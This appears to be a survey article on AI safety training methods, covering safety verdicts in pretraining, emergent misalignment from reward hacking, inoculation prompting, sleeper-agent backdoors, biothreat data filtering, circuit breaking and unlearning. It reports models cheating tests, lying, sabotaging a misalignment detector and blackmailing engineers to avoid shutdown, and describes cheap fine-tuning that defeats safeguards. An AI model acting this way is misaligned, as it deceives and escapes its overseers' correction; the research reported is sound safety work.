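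Li and colleagues instead teach the model to check itself. They divide the pretraining text into segments of about 100 words and use a small classifier to add a verdict, safe or unsafe, after each one. The text ends after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop. SafeLM's warning tags, by contrast, appear at random places and may come before the harmful passage. Post-training uses the same pattern of verdicts as pretraining. In the invented world, this method reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning to 2.2%, and accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0%.

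They then pretrained a model of SafeLM's size on 100 billion tokens of real text. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned to give verdicts only in post-training, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. Its attack success rate was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. SafeLM's rate rose above 75% after the harmful fine-tuning. Adversarial inputs, which need no training, also often got past SafeLM's safeguards.

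These results apply when a company runs the model and controls the fine-tuning, so that it can mix about 30 of its own post-training examples into each customer's data and make every answer begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, the attack success rate was 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. So if the weights are public, someone with harmful data can defeat the verdicts about as thoroughly as they can defeat SafeLM.

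### Checking the text and the model

Outsiders can examine SafeLM's safety text because Maini and colleagues published the rewritten pages, the refusals, the moral lessons and a version of the classifier. They also propose a safety report card for every dataset, showing the distribution of risk scores and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. The card is only as accurate as the classifier. Because it describes only the text, an auditor would still need the training records to confirm that a given model was trained on that text.

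Testing only the finished chatbot would miss most of the difference between SafeLM and the model trained on unmodified text. After safety post-training, both had attack success rates near zero. Straight after pretraining, when given the beginnings of harmful texts to continue, SafeLM had a rate of 11% and the other model 44%. An auditor checking whether a developer built safety into pretraining should therefore ask for the base model, or for permission to retest the chatbot after fine-tuning it on harmless data.

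## Preventing or correcting misbehaviour learned from reward hacking

A model can learn to misbehave after pretraining, while it is being trained to do useful work. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and sabotage. Ordinary safety training afterwards fixed its behaviour in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks it carried out on its own. Measures taken while the model was learning worked better, although some can leave misbehaviour that appears only with certain prompts.

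### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. If a warehouse robot gets a point each time a parcel lands on the delivery shelf, it can keep earning points by pushing one parcel off and putting it back. In programming, a model can pass the automatic tests by copying the expected results into its program, or by ending the program before the tests run. Training soon makes a hack common if it earns the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model's shortcut in one task can grow into a general habit of pursuing whatever it can get the evaluator to reward.

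Earlier work suggested that the damage might go beyond cheating. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from one narrow fault to many others is called emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in Anthropic's own training, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about some hacks, through either synthetic documents or hints in its instructions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that were vulnerable to those hacks. They then tested it in situations where nobody had rewarded it for misbehaving. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would monitor it. In another,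 it could frame a human colleague for breaking the law.

The model learned to cheat, and also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a sample of its reasoning in which the model decided to hide its goal of hacking Anthropic's servers and lied about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help code their own safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

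Because the researchers supplied the hacks, the study shows what can happen after a model cheats, but not how often a model would discover the hacks by itself.

### Why safety training on conversations missed the agent tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to correct the model with ordinary RLHF on chat-like requests. Misbehaviour on chat-like tests fell to zero. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained on some agent tasks, in which the model uses tools and takes a series of actions.

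This is likely because the correction covered only conversations. Such training rewards a model for giving people acceptable answers, but gives it no practice in refusing chances to tamper with files or blackmail an engineer. The model may not treat these situations as the same problem.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different fault. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers think that where this training left gaps, the models fell back on what pretraining text suggests an AI would do. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the safety training may have been partly tied to the name.

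They then tried several ways to close the gap. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate on three tests that tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's values | About 3% |
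| A larger set of those, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, about 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on these tests but differed outside them. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment, although its training data looked nothing like the temptation tests. Training on near-copies of the tests improved behaviour elsewhere much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

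Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

### Three measures that worked better

The most direct measure is to repair faulty tests or drop faulty tasks, because a model can't learn a hack that never earns a reward. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports renewed efforts to do both, but says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A stronger model can find loopholes that the people who wrote the tests missed.

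The second measure is more varied safety training. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary training conversations. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Misbehaviour on the temptation tests still fell faster than with the plain conversations, though the difference was small but significant. Such training can also be an after-the-fact correction, if it comes after a model has learned to cheat. In that case, its advantage over ordinary RLHF comes from covering more situations.

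The third measure is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that presents the hack as acceptable, then leave it out when people use the model. In the Anthropic study, this reduced wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. When the instructions strictly forbade hacking, the model learned to hack anyway and became more misaligned. Inoculation is a constraint built into training that limits what the model learns from cheating but doesn't prevent the cheating itself.

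According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it already uses inoculation when training Claude, as a backstop for reward hacks that go undetected.

### Why permission to cheat might help

Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which would normally teach it both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

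Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model. The arithmetic is easy to follow if a model has only two options, to hack or to solve the problem honestly. Let z be the model's internal score for hacking, so that the probability of a hack is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fine-tuning on an example of a hack raises log p, and the strength of its push on z is

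d(log p)/dz = 1 − p.

If the model would hack 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to hack has raised the probability of hacking to 95%, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found, as this predicts, that the more strongly a prompt made the original model misbehave, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, though the relationship was noisy. Tan and colleagues also tested a prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention the fault, and it had no protective effect.

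This explains less about the Anthropic study, where the model wrote its own answers and reinforcement learning rewarded the hacks whether or not the instructions allowed them. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character. A model that cheats with permission is only following instructions, but one that cheats against its instructions is behaving like a deceptive character, and rewarding the cheating may strengthen everything else associated with that character. This would also explain why strict prohibitions made the misbehaviour worse.

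Inoculation requires developers to know which fault to name before they train. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation could make models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect. In their four experiments, models still learned most of the useful skills in the training data.

### Replications in 2026

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result on an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at two ways to cheat. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to hack. Models trained with an inoculation prompt misbehaved about as much as models that never learned to hack, and training on a repaired version of the tasks also kept misbehaviour low.

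Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had less success with other open-weight models, which learned to hack but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. Inoculation brought no measurable benefit, but the experiment was a weak test of it because there was so little misbehaviour to reduce. The results do suggest that the spread from cheating to sabotage depends on the model and the training.

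Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, so that a developer would not have to control the later training. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten measures of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Some of the increase appeared before the model learned to hack.

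The documents did work when they created a new association. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences gave more answers that did so after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, such documents can add an association but do not easily remove one that pretraining has already formed. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a much larger set of documents might do better.

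Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about good AI behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Jose and Stastny's rewarded cheating, so a constraint added earlier is not always stronger. The inoculation prompt worked because it was present while the model was learning to cheat. A developer who later trains the model on faulty tasks without such a prompt shouldn't expect the earlier prompt to protect the model.

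### Faults that only some prompts bring out

A less reassuring explanation for inoculation's success is that the model may still learn the misbehaviour but tie it to the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models hacked almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. That is a good result if the prompt never appears again, but users may accidentally write something similar.

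Dubiński and colleagues tested this in small fine-tuning experiments. They asked models ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and then asked again with a cue that resembled the training data. For the first two rows of the table, the cue was a request to format the answer as Python code. For the third, it was a statement that the material was for a class.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | With a cue |
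|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The method in the second row is the closest to an after-the-fact correction, and it worked well. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common with the cue as without it, but still rare. Mixing the harmless data in from the start did just as well on ordinary questions but far worse with the cue. The amounts of data differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of early and late safety training, but it shows that results on ordinary questions are a poor guide to results with the cue.

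Inoculation prompts can trigger the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler's life, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". A model trained without this prompt gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training data. Most versions trained with it did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the prompt was added back. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in some versions. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close copies of it revived the persona.

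*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training and attaches it to an invented word. This didn't solve the problem, because prompts containing the word increased misbehaviour, often even when they negated the word.

Anthropic's version is probably less vulnerable. Its model trained on its own answers and wrote out its reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both help. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the answers came from another model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's model also learned to cheat on tests, which is a milder fault than imitating Hitler. But the 75% to 90% reduction comes from tests without the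 inoculation prompt, so it doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the prompt might bring back.

### Sleeper Agents and planted misbehaviour

An earlier experiment had shown that safety training can fail to remove misbehaviour tied to a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted weaknesses if it gave the year as 2024. The planted behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, created a false impression of safety.

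*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats Hubinger and colleagues' result as a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception. It reasons that if training can't remove a fault researchers know about, a naturally arising one should be even harder to remove. That doesn't follow, because Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to keep the bad behaviour separate from everything else, which makes it hard to remove. Misbehaviour that arises by accident may be less sharply separated. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, training on 10,000 harmless conversations nearly eliminated it, even when the cue was present.

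Planted faults don't always survive either. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the evidence on removing them by fine-tuning as mixed. The two kinds of fault are most alike in how correction fails, because safety training changes what a model does on the prompts used in training, and a fault that appears only on other prompts can remain. In the Anthropic study, those other prompts were a whole category of work, which testers can think of and try much more easily than they can guess a secret trigger.

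### What an auditor can check

An audit can easily miss misbehaviour that only a rare cue triggers. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains the cue, and the model misbehaves on 22% of those requests. An auditor who sends 1,000 typical requests has about a 2% chance of seeing any misbehaviour. A service that handles a million requests a day would have about 22 cases daily.

More tests help only if they cover the right situations. The auditor should test agent tasks as well as conversations, and should ask which scenarios the developer used in safety training. If the tests include those scenarios, a good score may mean only that the developer has trained away the misbehaviour in those cases. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall, so they value tests that are unlike anything in the training data.

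An auditor testing an inoculated model also needs the inoculation prompts, and should repeat the tests with those prompts, paraphrases of them and their opposites. Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the cues. Access to the model's internals could narrow the search. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts tend to revive more of the suppressed behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces. That similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than the prompt's wording alone.

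Repaired training tasks are easier to check, because an auditor with access to them can try to cheat and see whether the tests still give a reward. But the auditor can only check for hacks they think of, and a model in training may make thousands of attempts to find others.

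## Filtering biothreat-related text out of pretraining data

Unlike cheating and sabotage, helping someone build a biological weapon depends on what a model knows as well as what it tends to do, and refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether deleting the relevant documents before pretraining keeps a model from acquiring it. The filtered models learned much less about the subject, and further training restored the knowledge far more slowly than it undid a safeguard added after pretraining. But the models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, and other researchers have reversed the effects of similar filtering in biology models with few resources.

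### Choosing what to delete

The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They had about 410 million web documents to search, far too many to process with a large language model, so they built a two-stage filter.

The first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had labelled as related to biological threats. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in a labelled collection of biology papers were in threat-related papers. Documents with fewer than two listed terms stay in the training data without further checks, which was the case for 91.58% of the main pretraining documents.

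On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which can also appear in unrelated documents.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It checks only the documents flagged by the word list, and removes a document if it rates any part as more than about 1% likely to be relevant. The experts' examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the researchers had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other formats.

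The main experiments compare two filters. The "strong" filter uses only the word list, and it removed 8.42% of documents from the main pretraining text and 9.36% from a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. The "weak" filter treats the main text the same way but adds the classifier for the final collection, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

Filtering took little computation. The weak filter added 0.61% to the computation needed to train a model, and using both stages on all the text would have added 0.83%. Producing examples to train the classifier accounted for about two-thirds of that 0.83%. Pretraining again to correct a mistake in the filter would take far more, since each of these fairly small models took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors.

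### Measuring the missing knowledge

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion from the main text and 50 billion from the final collection. The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice to make up for the deletions. Everything else was the same, so differences between the models should come from the data.

The researchers avoided testing dangerous knowledge directly by using WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

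Many of the questions can be answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers showed three other models the options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868. They also used a second format, suited to 1,076 of the questions, that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each possible answer.

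| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the model trained with the weak filter still had half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The filtered models may have kept some relevant knowledge, or they may have found shortcuts that the researchers missed. The weakly filtered model's higher average on general tests comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

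The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice questions. They gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice with such questions, and both scores rose by about two points, so the gap barely changed.

However, the filter was well matched to the test because its word list came from the same collection of papers that the benchmark's creators had used to write questions. A developer without such a collection might not remove the right documents as reliably.

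### Circuit breaking

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains small additions to several layers of the finished, unfiltered model. The training aims to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text, and to make it orthogonal to the original activity (a dot product of zero) on text about the unwanted topic.

Suppose that before circuit breaking, a passage about a virus produced the activity (3, 4), and later layers responded to how strongly the activity pointed in that direction. If circuit breaking changes the activity to (4, −3), its dot product with the original is 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0. The later layers no longer receive the original signal, so the model can't interpret the passage. But the original weights are still there, along with any facts they hold.

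The researchers also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge and teaches the model to suppress it anyway.

| Test | Better method |
|---|---|
| General ability | About equal |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | Filtering, slightly |
| Prompts with 16 example questions and answers | Circuit breaking |
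| Prompts with adversarial text | Filtering, on average |
| Disturbed internal activity, multiple choice | Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training |
| Disturbed internal activity, options hidden | Filtering |
| Relevant information supplied in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Further training, harmful or harmless | Filtering |

For a company that keeps its weights private, circuit breaking looks at least as attractive as filtering, since it does well on ordinary questions and doesn't require a new pretraining run. The case for filtering depends mainly on how the model behaves after other people train it.

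Filtering and circuit breaking also work together. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to prompts with examples and to disturbances to their internal activity, and they did about as well on the other tests.

### How long the ignorance lasts

The researchers fine-tuned the models on the biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* counts a filtered model as resistant if it still scores below the original unfiltered model. The filtered models met that standard through all 10,000 steps, although their scores rose. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's score after a small amount of the same training.

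Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking and restored the biology scores of models trained with it, but the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

The researchers also tried teaching a filtered model false information. They had an AI model rewrite the papers with subtle errors in one version and absurd errors in another, then added the results to the final stage of pretraining. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models more familiar with biology questions, and that errors invented separately for each passage didn't form a coherent set of false beliefs.

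Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests, but an attacker could afford many more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50. The run did not fully reverse the effects of filtering, and doing so might cost more, but computing costs on this scale would deter very few people.

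Suitable data may be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably take more expertise to collect. Filtering therefore protects much better when the missing information is scarce than when anyone can download it.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtered models can still use biothreat-related information when it is in the prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biothreat-related papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the questions alone, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary.

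This is a serious gap now that many models can search the web. Adding circuit breaking to filtered models helped to close it, since they then often failed to answer correctly even when given the summary. But no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information together.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that runs the model itself. The company could give vetted scientists access to a restricted library and let the model read from it, while other users got only the filtered model.

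The models were also weak. The unfiltered model scored 53% on all 1,273 questions, including those answerable by shortcuts, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model of similar size, scored 72%. The researchers stopped improving their model once it reached about 50%, to save computation for the filtering experiments, and gave none of the models ordinary instruction training. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, or make better use of documents it finds, but the experiments don't test either possibility.

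### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained new models on what was left.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding biothreat-related text. On a set of AI-written test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate, but it was too expensive to use on all the pretraining data. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier did nearly as well. When Claude double-checked what the small classifier flagged, models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the test documents. A developer who chose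 a filter by its classification accuracy alone could easily have picked this combination.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The same formula gives 42% for the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* on the full multiple-choice set, and 84% with the answer options hidden. Some of the difference between the two projects may therefore come from the test format. Anthropic's model also had little harmful knowledge to begin with, scoring less than nine points above chance.

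Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose at the setting they chose. They left resistance to fine-tuning for future work. Anthropic has since cautioned that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### Filtered models of proteins and genomes

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein model, for instance, learns to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. These models are a hard test for filtering because developers usually publish the weights, and much of the data they leave out of training is public.

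The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, they reported that this weakened its predictions about human viruses. But *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* found that fine-tuning could restore some of the missing ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that some excluded knowledge came back quickly and that the model contained some useful signals before any further training. Wei, Siegel and Henderson's summary of that study, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, adds that Evo 2's predictions are still too weak and unreliable for easy misuse.

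Neither study compared Evo 2 with a version trained on unfiltered data, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the researchers recovered. Maiwald and colleagues made that kind of comparison by pretraining protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

One test compares a model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly. Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and hardly changed it on other proteins. The drop on viral proteins was greater in larger models. Between the smallest and largest size, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it, while on other proteins it rose by about 0.23 either way. *Shaping capabilities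 with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual words from ordinary text, also finds filtering more effective in larger models.

A single family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. The $80 doesn't cover finding the data, but most relevant protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one copy of each model, and they measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

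They conclude that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or the data. Restricting the data has some support, because leaving out particular viral families mostly affected predictions about those families. A model apparently can't learn much about one family from the others, so controlling a small amount of data could matter. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly describes filtering in open biology models as slowing or deterring misuse without blocking it.

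### The argument for keeping bad text

Deleting harmful text could also make a model harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model needs to see some toxic text to form a clear internal concept of toxicity, which developers can then suppress.

They represent each concept i by a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the model's internal activity, and define its entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

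Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

If the value is near 1, the concept shares its direction with something else, and suppressing one also disturbs the other. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples.

Li and colleagues then trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content. Afterwards, they tried to make the models less toxic with DPO or by steering, which pushes the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

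| Pretraining text | No correction | DPO | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% toxic | 49.5 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on toxic text was worse than the other model before correction but much better after it. Weak steering slightly reduced both models' ability to predict ordinary text, by similar amounts. Strong steering reduced it more in the model trained on toxic text. Steering became less effective again when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data.

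This is a good argument for a company that controls how people use its model, but a weaker one for open-weight models, because a user can leave out the steering and get the more toxic version. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit of DPO lasts through further training.

*Deep Ignorance* also replies that toxicity is a tendency, whereas biothreat expertise is a body of knowledge. A model can learn to be abusive from many kinds of text, without learning any particular fact. Precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, so deleting those documents can meaningfully reduce a model's biothreat expertise.

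To test this, the researchers attacked two models from the SafeLM project, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered to remove harmful content. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. After harmful fine-tuning, both models scored about 0.55. When the prompt contained examples of harmful answers, the filtered model complied more, scoring 0.85 against the other model's 0.67.

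The researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from different models, topics and tests. But circuit breaking made the models filtered for biology more resistant, when it should have worked badly on them if missing text always made a concept harder to suppress. A developer could also follow both findings by keeping some abusive forum posts and deleting the biothreat papers.

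### Telling ignorance from suppression

A low score on WMDP-Bio doesn't show whether a model lacks biothreat-related knowledge or only suppresses it. An auditor who has the weights can learn more by fine-tuning the model on harmless text and repeating the test. In *Deep Ignorance*, this was enough to bring back knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. A score that stays low still doesn't prove the knowledge is absent, since a more durable form of suppression might also survive the fine-tuning.

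Outsiders can try this on the original models because the researchers published filtered, unfiltered and circuit-broken versions along with their code. They did not release the documents they removed, so nobody else can check exactly what the filter deleted.

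## Keeping knowledge out of small models or unlearning it later

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the pretraining data kept biothreat-related knowledge out of a model even after extensive further training. Few teams can afford to pretrain models of that size repeatedly, so other researchers have compared ways of removing knowledge using smaller models and harmless subjects, mostly medicine. In these tests, the effects of methods used during pretraining usually lasted longer than those of unlearning applied to a finished model. But the amount of training text needed to undo plain filtering varied more than 800-fold between studies, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each study measured recovery.

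### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to produce models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters that were bad at medicine but normal at everything else. They chose medicine over weapons because small models know too little about weapons for a test to show whether that knowledge has been removed, but they do learn some medicine. Biology is also close enough to medicine that testing the models on it could show whether removing medical knowledge had damaged other knowledge.

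Most of these studies measure knowledge by prediction loss. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next in a text, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. Researchers average the loss over many medical papers. To see how long a safeguard lasts, they fine-tune the model on other medical papers until its loss falls to that of a model trained on unfiltered text, and count the tokens this takes.

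### Unlearning with RMU

The usual after-the-fact method in these comparisons is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It retrains a few layers of a finished model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity. Training minimises

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h is the activity of a middle layer, x_f is text on the unwanted subject and x_r is other text. The first term pulls the activity on unwanted text towards a fixed random direction u, with strength c. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activity on other text close to that of the original model, h₀. Circuit breaking is similar, but it only requires the new activity on unwanted text to be at right angles to the old.

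RMU looks very effective until somebody trains the model further. In Rathi and Radford's tests, it raised the loss on medical text to three times the level their best filter produced, but much of that increase disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps. RMU changes only three layers, so most of what the model learned about medicine is probably still in its weights.

### Filtering single tokens

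Filtering out whole documents is crude. Removing every web page that contained any medical tokens would have left only about 23% of the pages in Rathi and Radford's collection. Removing just the 18% of pages that their classifier judged to be medical would also have discarded non-medical text, because only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They found features inside an existing language model that respond to medical content, and used them to label tokens in a sample of documents. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over all the pretraining text. In one version, called masking, the medical tokens stay in the new model's input, but the model is never trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears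 in the input.

They express the effect as a compute slowdown. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a large slowdown can correspond to a much smaller increase in loss. If loss were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computation, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise loss by only 56%. The slowdown also doesn't measure how much work an attacker would need to restore the knowledge.

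The filtered models also did badly on medical questions, scoring around chance on two sets of exam questions. Models trained with token filtering scored slightly below normal on biology. On other subjects, the filtered models scored about normally. In free-form answers, token filtering made the model roughly 10 to 20 times less correct. One model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

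Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing masking took 3 times as many. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, so in this test a crude filter was barely more durable than unlearning.

Filtering also has to start early, because a filter can't undo the effect of pages the model has already trained on. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through pretraining, the filter was about ten times less effective. By contrast, the safety text that Sam and colleagues added to pretraining sometimes worked better when introduced later.

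### Refusing questions about a missing subject

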